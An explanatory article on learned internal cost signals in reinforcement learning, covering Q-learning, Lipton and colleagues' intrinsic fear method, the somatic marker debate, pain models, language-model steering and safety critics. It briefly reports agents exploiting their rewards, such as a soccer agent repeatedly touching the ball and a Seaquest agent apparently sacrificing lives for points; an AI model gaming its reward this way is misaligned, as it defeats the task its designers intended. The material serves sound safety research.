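# Learned internal cost signals in reinforcement learning agents

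## What is a learned internal cost signal?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that rates the result, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total it receives over time. Usually the number comes from whoever designed the task. Some researchers also have the program compute a second number, called an internal cost signal, that marks certain situations or actions as bad. A robot might compute this signal from the temperature of its motors, and a game-playing program from its own estimate that it is about to lose a life. The signal is learned if experience shapes some part of it.

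Researchers often model these signals on pain, fear or hunger. Here, those words describe a signal's effect on behaviour and leave open whether the machine feels anything. The comparison has some basis in neuroscience. *Pain* (2019), a review in *Neuron*, treats the core function of pain as motivational, meaning that pain directs behaviour away from harm both immediately and in the long run.

### The parts of a reinforcement learning agent

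The agent is the program that makes the decisions, and everything it interacts with is its environment. At each step the agent is in some state, picks an action, and receives a new state and a reward, which is a single number. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state.

A good agent tries to maximise the return, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as the discounted sum of future rewards. A reward that arrives k steps later is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on.

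Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with five squares in a column. Both end squares end the episode. Entering the bottom square, the goal, gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. From the three squares in between, the agent can move up or down. When the discount factor γ is 0, only the last step before the goal has any value. When γ = 1, a detour doesn't reduce the return, so moving up from the middle square is worth as much as moving down. When γ = 0.9, the downward moves are worth 1, 0.9 and 0.81, counting back from the goal, so the agent has a reason to take the shortest path.

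The agent has to find these values from experience. Q-learning, one of the standard methods, corrects one estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and η is the learning rate, which scales the correction. The target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, as the agent currently estimates it. The bracketed expression is the prediction error. When the target exceeds the old estimate, the error is positive and the estimate rises; when the target is lower, the estimate falls.

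In Murphy's column, with η = 1 and every value starting at 0, value spreads back from the goal one square per episode. The first episode to reach the goal sets the value of the last downward step to 1, the second raises the step before it to 0.9, and the third raises the one before that to 0.81.

Penalties spread back to earlier steps much less readily than rewards. Suppose the bottom square gives a reward of −1 instead of 1. The value of the last step down drops to −1, but the agent could go up from there instead, at a value of 0. The target uses the maximum of these values, so none of the penalty reaches the square above. A penalty moves back a step only once the agent has found every action in a state to be bad. These values are correct for an agent that always takes the best action, but Q-learning agents sometimes take random actions in order to learn. In a common textbook exercise, such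 an agent learns to walk along the edge of a cliff and occasionally steps off.

Q is a table when there are few states, and a neural network estimates it when there are many. The best-known such network is the deep Q-network (DQN), which usually trains on random batches of past steps drawn from a store called a replay buffer.

### From reward to internal cost

The reward in these definitions is extrinsic, meaning that the task's designer decides what is rewarded. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) objects that standard theory therefore skips the question of what should count as rewarding, which matters for living things. An intrinsic reward is one that the agent computes from its own states or predictions. Most work has used it as a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, which some papers call curiosity, so that the agent keeps exploring when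 the task rarely gives any reward.

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that penalises itself for entering states that its own model predicts are likely to end in catastrophe. This penalty is an internal cost signal in the full sense, because the agent computes a number that marks a state or action as bad and influences what the agent chooses. A cost weight sets how much the penalty counts against the extrinsic reward.

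The definition is imprecise. A low Q-value already marks an action as bad, so in a loose sense every agent that learns Q-values has an internal cost. The designs covered here add a separate quantity that engineers can train, inspect and scale apart from the task reward. The word "internal" is also imprecise. A temperature sensor is inside the robot's body, but the learning algorithm treats its reading as another input from the environment. Yoshida and colleagues caution against taking the words "internal" and "external" too literally.

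### Why not one large penalty?

Instead of using a learned cost signal, a designer could add a fixed penalty, such as −1,000, to the extrinsic reward for every disaster. This may well be enough in a small problem where the agent stores its values in a table. In larger problems, the agent can forget the penalty. Lipton and colleagues point out that a DQN stops avoiding disasters once examples of them have dropped out of its replay buffer.

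The penalty can also arrive too late to help. In Cart-Pole, a standard exercise, the agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left and right. Lipton and colleagues noticed that on their bad runs, the warning signal came on only in the last five moves before a failure, when the agent could no longer correct its course.

The agent learns the size of a penalty by incurring it, and it may not survive doing so. Losing a life in an Atari game is harmless, but losing a robot is expensive.

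An internal signal can help with forgetting because it can come from a separate model with its own memory, and with lateness because it can rise well before the disaster. Destruction is harder to prevent, because the signal would have to be trained on something other than the agent's own accidents. The agent that Lipton and colleagues built still has to experience some catastrophes before it has any examples to learn from.

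### A robot with two routes

A hypothetical delivery robot has two routes to its goal. The short route earns a reward of 10 but passes a furnace, and the robot's internal signal registers a heat cost of 4. The long route earns a reward of 8 and has no heat cost. These figures are full returns, so discounting can be ignored. With cost weight w, the short route is worth 10 − 4w and the long route is worth 8.

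| Cost weight w | Short route | Long route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | short |
| 0.25 | 9 | 8 | short |
| 0.5 | 8 | 8 | tie |
| 1 | 6 | 8 | long |

The robot's choice of route changes at w = 0.5. Below that point, the robot registers the heat but still walks past the furnace. An observer who saw only its route could not tell it from a robot with no heat signal. So having an internal cost signal does not by itself show that an agent prefers anything different.

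A very large weight causes a different problem. Suppose the long route produces a little heat, say 0.1, and the robot can also stay in its dock for a reward of 0. At any weight above 80, the robot never leaves the dock.

### What the agent can learn

When an agent "learns to fear" something, at least three different things may change with experience, but most designs learn only one or two of them.

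One component is the harm predictor, which estimates how bad a state is or will soon become. In Lipton and colleagues' system, this is the fear model, a neural network that outputs the probability that a state leads to catastrophe within a set number of moves. For the robot, it would be a model that predicts a corridor's heat before the robot enters. If the model predicts a heat cost of 1 when the true cost is 4, the robot keeps taking the short route until w reaches 2.

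Lipton and colleagues set the cost weight by hand, at 40 for a toy problem and 0.5 for three Atari games, which suggests how little guidance there is about the right scale. A program can also learn a weight. Murphy describes a method by Hu and colleagues that puts an adjustable weight on an extra reward term and tunes it by bilevel optimisation. The agent learns under the current weight in an inner loop, and the program adjusts the weight in an outer loop to improve performance on the original task.

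The original task gives the robot a reward of 10 for the short route and 8 for the long one, so a weight tuned on that reward alone would settle below 0.5, and the heat signal would no longer change which route the robot takes. A learned weight protects the robot only if the outer loop's score also includes the damage.

An observer can easily confuse the heat the robot predicts with the weight it gives to heat, because the robot's choice depends only on the product of the two. A robot that avoids the furnace may weigh heat heavily or overestimate it. More data about corridors would correct an overestimate but not an excessive weight.

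The last candidate is the reward function, the rule that determines what counts as good or bad. Murphy's example comes from MineDojo, a project that trains agents in the video game Minecraft. Its developers had no simple test for whether an agent had achieved a goal such as shearing a sheep, so they trained a reward model on a large collection of videos with accompanying text. The model takes the last few frames and the goal in words, and returns a reward.

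The homeostatic agents of Yoshida and colleagues do not have a learned internal cost signal, although their reward depends on the agent's bodily state. The same meal raises a hungry agent's reward and lowers an overfed one's. A fixed formula computes this reward from bodily state, and the agent learns only how to act under it.

### Where the signal acts

Once the agent has a cost estimate, the designer must decide where to use it. There are four main places, and the same estimate can have quite different effects in each.

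The simplest is the reward. The agent subtracts w times the cost from each extrinsic reward and learns from the result as if the designer had written it that way. The robot then receives 10 − 4w for the short route, and everything downstream, including its value function, reflects the heat. Adding terms to a reward can backfire. Murphy gives the case of a soccer-playing agent with a bonus for touching the ball, which may learn to touch it again and again instead of trying to win. (Some additions provably leave the best policy unchanged, but a plain subtraction of heat cost is not generally one of them.)

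Lipton and colleagues instead subtract the penalty from the value target, the quantity towards which Q-learning moves its estimate. The penalty is the fear model's output for the new state multiplied by the cost weight. Within a single update, this is the same arithmetic as subtracting the penalty from the reward. However, the replay buffer keeps the original reward, and the agent recomputes the penalty each time it revisits a stored step. A step stored early in training, when the fear model was little better than chance, therefore gets a more accurate penalty later on. If the agent had included the early penalty in the stored reward, the error would have remained for as long as the step stayed in the buffer.

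The signal can also directly affect which action the agent chooses, without changing its value estimates. In an earlier design by Hans and colleagues, cited by Lipton and colleagues, a safety function identifies unsafe states and a backup model steers the agent away from them. A robot built this way might still value the short route at 10, but it turns back near the furnace because a separate mechanism takes over. If someone disabled that mechanism, the robot would go down the hot corridor.

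Finally, the signal can serve as a limit. The agent maximises its extrinsic reward while keeping the cost below some threshold, without trading one against the other. With a heat limit of 3, the robot may not use the short route at all. This depends on an accurate prediction, since the robot would still enter the corridor if its model predicted a heat of 2 there. If the prediction is accurate, the limit holds however large the reward is. If the short route gave a reward of 1,000, the robot would still take the long route, whereas a robot that subtracts weighted heat from its reward would take the short one at any weight below 248.

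## What do pain and gut feeling do in people, and does the analogy hold?

Neuroscience has a well-known counterpart to the mechanism that turns the delivery robot back near the furnace without changing how it values the route. In the early 1990s, the neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed the somatic marker hypothesis to explain the behavior of a group of patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain. Their intelligence was largely intact, but they made bad decisions in everyday life. Damasio thought they had lost an emotional signal that other people acquire from experience.

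Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, describe a somatic marker as a feeling that a person has learned to associate with the predicted outcome of an option. A negative marker acts as an alarm when the person considers that option, and a positive one acts as an incentive. The person may not notice the marker. The body may not react either, because the brain can re-create the effect of a bodily reaction through what Damasio called an "as-if" loop. According to the survey *Unconscious knowledge*, the brain bypasses the body in this way more often than not.

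### The Iowa Gambling Task

Much of the argument concerns a card game in which the player gets a loan of $2,000 in play money and chooses cards from four decks. Every card wins the player a fixed amount, and some also carry a loss.

| Deck | Win per card | Losses per 10 cards | Pattern of losses | Net per 10 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $1,250 | smaller, frequent | −$250 |
| B | $100 | $1,250 | large, rare | −$250 |
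| C | $50 | $250 | smaller, frequent | +$250 |
| D | $50 | $250 | larger, rare | +$250 |

Players know only that they should finish with as much money as possible. They don't know the payoffs or that the game ends after 100 cards. The order of the cards also makes the bad decks look good at first. Deck B, for example, pays $100 nine times in a row before its first loss, which is $1,250.

The best-known result comes from *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), by Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues. They interrupted the game after 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask players what they knew. They also measured skin conductance, which rises with slight sweating and is used as a measure of emotional arousal. Healthy players began to favour the good decks and to show a rise in skin conductance in the five seconds before they took a card from a bad deck.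 Both changes came before the players could say which decks were bad. On the researchers' timeline, players had a hunch by about card 50 and could explain the game by about card 80.

The patients' skin responded to wins and losses after each card, as it did in healthy players, but they never developed the anticipatory response. Some worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them. This matters for agent design because it suggests that knowing an option is bad and being moved to avoid it are separate functions, and that damage can remove one without the other.

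### What the players knew

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the original questions had missed much of what players knew. It is easy to give a poor answer to "Tell me all you know about what is going on." They instead gave 20 students a detailed questionnaire, on which the students rated each deck, estimated its average result and the size and frequency of its losses, and named the deck they would choose if they could keep only one. Another 20 students answered the original questions, and their results matched the statistically significant findings of 1997.

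Maia and McClelland also changed the definition of a good choice, because the $100 decks are ahead early in the game. They counted a choice as good if it came from one of the two decks with the best average in that player's own experience so far. At every interruption, starting with the one after card 20, most players could identify such a deck. Players reported the right strategy more reliably than they followed it. Apart from one student who seemed to play at random, only one player repeatedly chose well without giving figures to justify it, and her explanation in words showed that she understood the decks.

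So the players could have chosen well without an unconscious marker. Maia and McClelland didn't claim to have ruled one out, since a player who can report a fact when asked may still have chosen for another reason.

The skin-conductance evidence has a separate weakness. In the original game, the bad decks also have the most variable payoffs. Tomb and colleagues, whose work Maia and McClelland cite, altered the game so that the good decks had the most variable payoffs. Players' skin conductance then rose more before they chose from the good decks, which they clearly preferred. Damasio's group replied that the response might reflect a positive marker in the altered game and a negative one in the original. Even if so, a signal that rises before both good and bad choices can't serve as an internal cost unless something else indicates which kind of choice is coming. Maia and McClelland note that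 the group had not produced another bodily measure that does.

They also had a different explanation for the patients, who may have trouble giving up a choice that used to pay. Deck B is well suited to exposing that trouble. When Fellows and Farah reordered the cards to remove the early advantage of the $100 decks, the patients did about as well as healthy players.

Bechara and colleagues answered that a marker helps a person act well whether or not the person knows the facts, so the hypothesis had never required players to be ignorant. They argued against the idea that conscious knowledge produces the skin response, because patients who had the knowledge showed no response. They also argued that giving up a rewarded choice itself requires an emotional "stop" signal. The patients do leave a bad deck after a loss, but they return to it sooner and more often than other players. Stout's mathematical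 model suggested that the most recent outcome guides their choices.

An ordinary learning rule can produce that last pattern. Suppose a Q-learning agent treats each card as a complete task, starts with every value at 0, and has a learning rate of 0.5. After nine wins from deck B, its estimate for the deck is just under 100. The tenth card, a net loss of 1,150, lowers the estimate to about −525. If the agent then tries the deck again, three more wins bring the estimate to 22 and a fourth brings it to 61. Its estimate for either good deck can't exceed 50, because no card in them pays more than that. The agent goes back to deck B because its learning rate is too high for rare losses, not because it lacks an emotion. But some patients could say that the deck was bad while they chose it, and this learning rule doesn't reproduce that.

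In their answer to the reply, Maia and McClelland (2005) noted that at least 80% of their players knew by card 50 that the $50 decks were the good ones, while the 1997 study found no statistically significant difference in skin conductance before that point. They also noted that the ventromedial cortex could influence choices without involving the body, because it connects directly to the striatum, a region that helps to select actions. Damage to the connected parts of the striatum also makes it hard to give up a choice that is no longer rewarded. They argued that the existing results didn't refute somatic markers but gave no reason to postulate them.

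Researchers still disagree about the hypothesis. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* treats it as a weakened version of the James–Lange theory, a nineteenth-century proposal that emotional feelings depend on feedback from the body. The claim that people choose well before they know anything has held up poorly. The finding that some patients fail to act on what they know is better established, because both sides accept it and disagree only about its cause.

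### Pain as a teaching signal

Pain is a better model for an internal cost signal than gut feeling, partly because the neuroscientist Ben Seymour has already described it in terms of reinforcement learning in *Pain*. In his account, pain is the internal reinforcement signal that the brain uses for learning, as distinct from nociception, the nervous system's detection of harmful stimuli. A child who touches a hot stove pulls back at once, which limits the burn, but the larger benefit is that the child learns to avoid hot stoves.

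To get that benefit, the brain has to work out what led to the pain. If five actions in a row end in pain, which one was the mistake? Seymour's answer is that the brain learns from differences between successive predictions, so that the expectation of pain moves back to the earliest reliable warning. For a sequence of events that the animal can't control, the rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + η [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

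Unlike Q-learning, this rule does not take a maximum over actions, so pain spreads back to earlier warnings as easily as the reward did in Murphy's column of squares.

Several systems use these predictions. Innate reflexes pull the hand away within a few hundred milliseconds. Pavlovian learning, which made Pavlov's dogs salivate at a signal for food, triggers such defensive responses before the pain starts. Instrumental learning finds new actions that prevent or end the pain. A person with a mental model of the situation can also learn from instruction or by watching someone else, so a child can learn to avoid the stove without touching it.

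The same injury can hurt a lot on one occasion and very little on another, partly because of the person's expectations and competing goals. *Consciousness in active inference* cites studies in which patients who were openly given pain relief in a medical setting felt considerably more relief than patients given drugs without their knowledge. In a model by Fields that Seymour discusses, the brain suppresses pain when escaping or getting an important reward matters more.

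Seymour's *Pain* treats this variability as tuning, whereas many researchers have taken it as a sign that pain is an imprecise and subjective measure of damage. If the signal exists to direct behaviour, its best strength depends on what the animal can still learn and do, as well as on the state of the tissue. Uncertainty, for example, makes the brain learn faster from each painful event. The delivery robot's heat sensor, by contrast, gives the same reading whether the robot is on a routine trip or escaping from a fire.

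The explanation that pain takes whatever value best serves control can fit almost any observation unless someone first works out what that value would be. This requires specifying the costs, probabilities and actions involved.

### Behaviour after an injury

In *Homeostasis after injury*, Mahajan, Dayan and Seymour (2026) supply them for one small case. They model a person considering a demanding activity, such as fetching groceries, who isn't sure whether an injury has healed. The model is a partially observable Markov decision process, so the agent can't see the true state and has to act on probabilities. There are two states, injured and healthy, and the consequences are as follows.

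| Action | If injured | If healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Demanding activity | −400 | +100 |
| Rest | +100 | −100 |
| Probe the injury | −4 | 0 |
| Do nothing for now | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Either activity or rest ends the episode. Probing, such as putting weight on the leg, gives the agent good evidence about its state, while doing nothing gives weak evidence.

Let b be the probability the agent assigns to being injured. Activity is worth 100 − 500b on average and rest is worth 200b − 100, so the two are equal when b is 2/7, or about 0.29. At b = 0.5, activity is worth −150 and rest is worth 0, so an agent that had to choose immediately would rest. If it could learn its true state first, it would get 100 either way, by resting if injured and being active if healthy. Full information is therefore worth 100 at b = 0.5, while a single probe reduces the agent's reward by only 2 on average. In the simulations,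 the agent probes repeatedly until it is confident enough to choose between activity and rest. This would explain why people keep testing a sore joint even though it hurts.

Mahajan and colleagues equate the belief b with tonic pain, the lasting ache after an injury, and the expected cost of probing with phasic pain, the brief, sharp pain when someone tests the injured part. On this reading, a person can still ache after an injury has healed because the brain still infers that the injury is there.

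They then simulated an agent that had already recovered, and raised the penalty for probing an injury from 4 to 16. A healthy agent never incurs this penalty, but it doesn't know it is healthy, so it expects some penalty from probing. At the higher setting, the agent preferred to do nothing, which gave it little information about its condition. Over 1,000 simulated episodes, its false belief therefore lasted longer, and it more often ended up resting unnecessarily. (One sentence in the paper calls rest the optimal choice here, but this must be a slip, since the paper gives a healthy agent 100 for activity and −100 for rest.) A healthy agent that starts out almost certain it is injured is also slow to change its belief, and an injured agent that starts out almost certain it is healthy makes extra painful probes before it rests.

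Mahajan and colleagues did not test any of this on patients. The true state also stays fixed during an episode, so the simulated injury neither heals nor gets worse. The agent learns only which state it is in, not what is harmful, because the researchers chose the values in the table and the agent's policy takes them as given. The model does show how avoidance can keep a mistake from being corrected. A delivery robot that overestimates the heat in the hot corridor stays out of it, so it doesn't collect the data that would correct the estimate.

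### A gut feeling for a language model

Glover (2026), in *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, tested a version of the somatic marker hypothesis on Gemma 3 1B, a small Google language model. Glover used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Glover compared eight emotional texts with eight neutral ones and found 310 features in a late layer that responded only to the emotional texts.

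Glover recorded the model's features while it processed text about an experience, kept the 50 that most distinguished that experience from the others, and converted them into a vector, the "echo" of the title. When a later situation resembled the stored experience, the program added the echo to the model's activity during text generation.

Glover calls the decision test an analogue of the Iowa Gambling Task, but the test has no decks, payoffs or repeated play. The model chooses between a blue path, where earlier travellers suffered injuries and delays, and a red path, where they arrived safely. The model has a strong bias towards blue and towards whichever path comes first in the prompt. Glover compared four conditions, with 40 valid responses in each.

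| What the model had | Good choices |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20% |
| Vector alone | 22% |
| Written knowledge alone | 52% |
| Knowledge and vector | 80% |

The difference between 52% and 80% is unlikely to be chance, but it seems to come entirely from the version of the prompt that put the blue path first. In that version, the vector helped the model overcome a bias, and good choices rose from 10% with knowledge alone to 70% with both knowledge and the vector. Each order contributed half of the responses, so when the red path came first the model must have chosen well about 95% of the time with knowledge alone and 90% with both, which means the vector didn't help there.

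That may still be a real effect of the stored emotion. If the vector had only made the choice more random, the vector alone should have pushed the result towards 50%, and it didn't. But Glover ran no control in the decision test with a random vector, or one from an unrelated emotion, at the same strength. Any large disturbance might weaken the model's bias enough for the written knowledge to determine the choice, and this disturbance was large, as about half of the responses drifted into unrelated stories. Glover also didn't fix the strength in advance, but took it from a sweep in which good choices jumped from 15% to 67% at the value used in the test.

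In a separate experiment, the model continued stories set in places that resembled, to varying degrees, one where it had "experienced" danger. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how threatening each story was and was not told the condition. The ratings rose more steeply with resemblance when the model had the vector (slope 0.80) than when it had nothing (0.56). A written summary of the danger gave a slope of 1.20, and adding the vector to the summary gave 1.13, so here the vector didn't amplify the effect of knowing about the danger. Google makes both models, although Glover presents Gemini as an independent judge from a different company.

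In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran the four-deck game on agents built from language models. The agents received their gains and losses after each choice and learned the game at roughly the same pace as people. Before the game, the researchers induced an emotion by having the model imagine a scene. On average, this did not significantly change how the agents played. In some combinations of model and agent design, inducing anger made the agents less sensitive to penalties, and it could also reduce their early exploration.

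This result doesn't contradict Glover's, because the two experiments manipulated different things. A somatic marker is tied to a particular option, whereas an imagined scene sets a general mood unrelated to deck B. Still, the result is a reason not to expect that adding emotion to a language model will generally improve its decisions.

Glover's experiment suggests that a network can have knowledge and fail to act on it, and that changing its internal activity can partly correct this. Researchers call such changes steering, and outsiders could make them too. The experiment can't show how an agent would acquire such a signal from reward, because the model received no reward and learned nothing between trials. It also can't show what the signal would do over a long task, where early choices change which later ones are available. The strength of the vector is only loosely comparable to a cost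 weight, because a cost weight scales a number with a definite meaning, such as heat, while strengthening Glover's vector also disrupts the text.

### What an engineer can borrow

The most usable idea in the injury model is to treat damage as something the agent has to infer. Mahajan (2025), in *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines*, extends this to robots that repeat the same movements. The robot learns its normal sensor readings during a movement and treats a mismatch as a sign of a fault. It can learn these readings without first breaking down. *Neural Associative Skill Memories for safer robotics and modelling human sensorimotor repertoires* describes the method and likens it to the way unexpected signals from the body lead the brain to infer an injury. Mahajan's thesis also treats fear as a separate bias on choice, which is another design that engineers can test directly.

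Engineers can also copy how people weigh the risk of probing against what they would learn. An agent that always avoids suspected damage may never discover that it was wrong, so it should be able to run a low-risk test when the result would change what it does. Seymour adds that the cost signal may need to vary with the situation, but doesn't specify by how much.

The bodily part of the somatic marker hypothesis applies to robots only as an analogy. Researchers dispute whether even people's decisions need to depend on signals from the body, and a robot doesn't need to change its physical state, such as its motor temperature, to evaluate a corridor as bad.

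The patients who knew and chose badly are also a poor guide to standard reinforcement learning agents. A Q-learning agent has no separate store of facts about the decks. If it has learned that deck B is bad, its value for deck B is low, and it picks another deck except when exploring. It therefore has no gap between knowledge and action for a marker to close, though a separate signal might still help it remember or predict rare disasters. A language model, by contrast, can state that the blue path is dangerous and then take it. In that respect Glover's model is more like the patients than a Q-learning agent is, even though it never learned from a reward during the test.

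## How can an agent learn to fear states that lead to disaster?

An agent that has learned to avoid a disaster stops collecting examples of it, and in deep reinforcement learning this can make the agent forget to avoid it. In 2016, Lipton and colleagues proposed intrinsic fear, which uses the fear model and its penalty to address this problem in deep Q-networks. Their 2018 revision added three Atari games and two theorems. Other researchers had already built safety signals for small problems that fit in a table, but intrinsic fear was the first use of learned fear in deep reinforcement learning.

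### How a network forgets a cliff

Lipton and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a game called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right. The player's position is between 0 and 1, and each game starts between 0.25 and 0.75. Every turn, the player moves 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise of about the same size, and earns a reward equal to its position. The player therefore earns more reward on higher ground, but if it goes past either end, it falls off and the game ends.

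The solution is a single threshold, below which the agent goes right and above which it goes left. A DQN finds a near-optimal threshold quickly. With more training, it collapses into going right from everywhere, falls, relearns the threshold, and collapses again. The networks settle into a constant rate of falls despite further training.

While the replay buffer contains plenty of falls, the network learns low values near the edge. Once the falls have dropped out, ground further to the right looks better in all the remaining data. The network uses one set of weights for every position, so updates for the middle of the hill also shift its estimates at the edge, and the buffer no longer has data to keep those estimates low. A table of values doesn't have this problem, because the entry for a position changes only when the agent goes there.

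A bigger buffer only slows this down. Suppose an agent stores every step and falls 100 times in its first 10,000 steps. After a million more steps without a fall, only about one in 300 random batches of 32 steps will include a fall.

Lipton and colleagues tried to prevent forgetting by showing the network its old catastrophes more often, but this worked no better than the plain DQN. If forgetting were the agent's only problem, these reminders should have helped. They concluded that the agent also needs a danger zone around the catastrophe, so that it learns to turn back before the last step. They give no figures for the comparison, so it is hard to judge how thorough the attempt was.

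### How intrinsic fear works

The only outside information the method needs is a way to recognise a catastrophe once it has happened. A catastrophe is the end of the game in Adventure Seeker and Cart-Pole, and the loss of any life in the Atari games.

Alongside the replay buffer, the agent keeps a list of danger states and a list of safe states. After a catastrophe, it adds the last few states of the game to the danger list and the earlier ones to the safe list. The fear radius is the number of states it adds to the danger list. If the player falls on turn 60 and the radius is 5, the last five states go on the danger list and the other 55 go on the safe list. If the game was shorter than the radius, every state in it goes on the danger list.

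After each turn, the program updates the DQN and the fear model once each. Half of the fear model's batch comes from the danger list and half from the safe list, no matter how rare catastrophes have become. The fear model therefore keeps training on old catastrophes long after the DQN has stopped.

Because of this balanced sampling, the fear model's output isn't the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose the danger list has 1,000 entries and the safe list has 99,000. One stretch of the hill appears 20 times on the danger list and 980 times on the safe list, so a player there fell soon afterwards 2% of the time. In balanced batches, however, that stretch makes up 2% of the danger examples and about 1% of the safe ones, so an accurate classifier would output about 0.67. The output still helps to rank states by danger, but a designer can't set the penalty by multiplying the harm of a catastrophe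 by that output.

The labels also depend on how well the agent was playing. A state is labelled dangerous if the agent crashed soon afterwards, even if a more skilful agent would have avoided the crash. Poor play early in training can therefore make safe states look dangerous.

The program subtracts the penalty from the Q-learning target:

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λ d(s′)

Here d(s′) is the fear model's output for the new state, and λ is the fear factor, which is the cost weight in this design. The formula includes γ to match ordinary Q-learning, although the 2016 version prints it without γ. If the step ends in catastrophe, there is no next action to value, so the target is r − λ.

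Suppose the player stands at 0.95, so the reward is 0.95. The fear factor is 40, the value Lipton and colleagues used for this game; the other numbers are invented for illustration. Let γ be 0.95, and let the best next action be worth 20 from the position on either side, which discounts to 19. The fear model outputs 0.3 for the position to the right and 0.1 for the one to the left.

| Step | Reward | Discounted next value | Fear penalty | Target |
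|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, towards the edge | 0.95 | 19 | 40 × 0.3 = 12 | 7.95 |
| Left, away from the edge | 0.95 | 19 | 40 × 0.1 = 4 | 15.95 |

The penalty makes moving left clearly better, even though neither step leads off the hill. Without it, both targets would be 19.95 and the agent would have no reason to turn back.

The fear model starts out untrained, so the program phases in the penalty. The fear factor rises linearly from 0 to its full value over a set number of steps (1,000 in Adventure Seeker). At step 500 the factor would be 20, and the two targets in the table would be 13.95 and 17.95.

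### What the theorems guarantee

An agent that avoids danger may also avoid reward. The first theorem limits this loss for an agent with a perfect danger detector and rewards between 0 and 1. If the best policy for the original task visits danger states with probability at most e, the best policy under fear loses at most λe in average reward.

The fear penalty lowers the reward of the original best policy by at most λe, because that policy visits danger states with probability at most e. The policy that is best under the penalty must do at least as well when penalties are included, and removing them can't lower its reward. Its reward on the original task is therefore within λe of the best possible.

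For Adventure Seeker, the bound is nearly useless. With λ = 40, it permits a loss of 0.4 when e is 0.01, and a loss of 1, the most any policy could lose, once e reaches 0.025. An optimal agent also has a reason to stay near the edge of the hill, where the reward is highest, so there is no obvious reason to expect e to be tiny. The real loss can still be small, since an agent that hovers around 0.9 gives up at most about 0.1 per turn.

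With the fear factor λ of 0.5 from the Atari experiments, an e of 0.025 would give a maximum loss of 0.0125 if the rewards were on the same scale. The guarantee gets stronger as λ gets smaller, and at λ = 0 the agent has no fear and loses nothing. The theorem limits lost reward but not the number of catastrophes.

The second theorem replaces the perfect detector with a learned classifier. The possible loss from the classifier's mistakes grows with the fear factor and the classifier's flexibility, and shrinks with more labelled examples. If the classifier is poor, the agent may do better to plan with a lower discount factor, because errors then build up over fewer steps.

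The bound on the classifier's error is even less practical, because it includes a factor of 3,200. For a classifier with a VC dimension of 100 (a standard measure of flexibility, and a small value for a neural network), the agent would need more than 320,000 labelled states before the bound on its error rate dropped below 100%. Each fear model also learns from states that the agent visited under the previous one, and the new model may lead the agent to different states. Lipton and colleagues add a further term for this shift in an appendix, and the fear factor multiplies that term as well.

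### What happened in the experiments

In Adventure Seeker, the fear radius was 5, and every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. This is the clearest success in the paper but also the easiest test, since the state is one number and the agent can escape in a few moves.

Cart-Pole needed more tuning. A plain DQN typically had 4,000 to 5,000 catastrophes. With a short fear radius, some agents had only a few hundred and then survived for millions of steps, while others kept failing because the warning came too late. In the better runs, the fear model often output values between 0.1 and 0.5, so the agent could distinguish mild danger from immediate danger.

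Lipton and colleagues therefore lengthened the radius to 20, so that similar states could appear on both lists and get an intermediate score. Early in training, however, every game lasted fewer than 20 moves, so the agent put every state on the danger list and the fear model learned to rate them all as dangerous. They solved this problem by phasing in the penalty over a million steps. With these settings, intrinsic fear far outperformed the plain DQN.

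The Atari results are mixed. In Seaquest, where the player shoots fish and has to surface for oxygen, intrinsic fear raised the score but left the catastrophe rate about the same, so a higher score is poor evidence that fear is working as intended. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have found a strategy in which sacrificing lives earned it more points.

In Asteroids, the improvement over the DQN was larger. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only on reaching the other side. The plain DQN never scored within the time limit, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned quickly. The fear penalty can't have helped here by preventing forgetting, because the DQN had not yet learned anything useful. It probably helped by giving the agent feedback long before its first successful crossing. The penalty isn't potential-based shaping, which leaves the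 best policy unchanged, so it could also change the policy the agent eventually learns.

### Safety critics

Many later designs replace the fear model with a safety critic, a network that estimates future failure in much the same way as a value function estimates future reward. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained theirs with the rule

Q_safe(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) γ_safe E[Q_safe(s′, a′)]

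I(s) is 1 if the state is a failure and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over what might happen next. This method uses no fear radius. If γ_safe is 0.9, the score is 0.81 when failure is certain in two steps, about 0.35 at ten steps, and about 0.12 at twenty. The agent gets a graded warning by design, whereas the Cart-Pole agents got one only on their better runs. Because a′ is the action the policy actually takes next, rather than the best one available, a failure affects earlier estimates more readily than a penalty does in Q-learning.

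Srinivasan and colleagues used these scores to block actions. The agent samples several actions and rejects any that score above a threshold. If it rejects them all, it takes the least risky one. In one test, the agent could reach its goal by a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a longer way round. It took the longer way with a threshold of 0.05 and the bridge with a threshold of 0.2. A designer can choose this threshold more easily than a fear factor of 40, at least if the scores are close to true probabilities.

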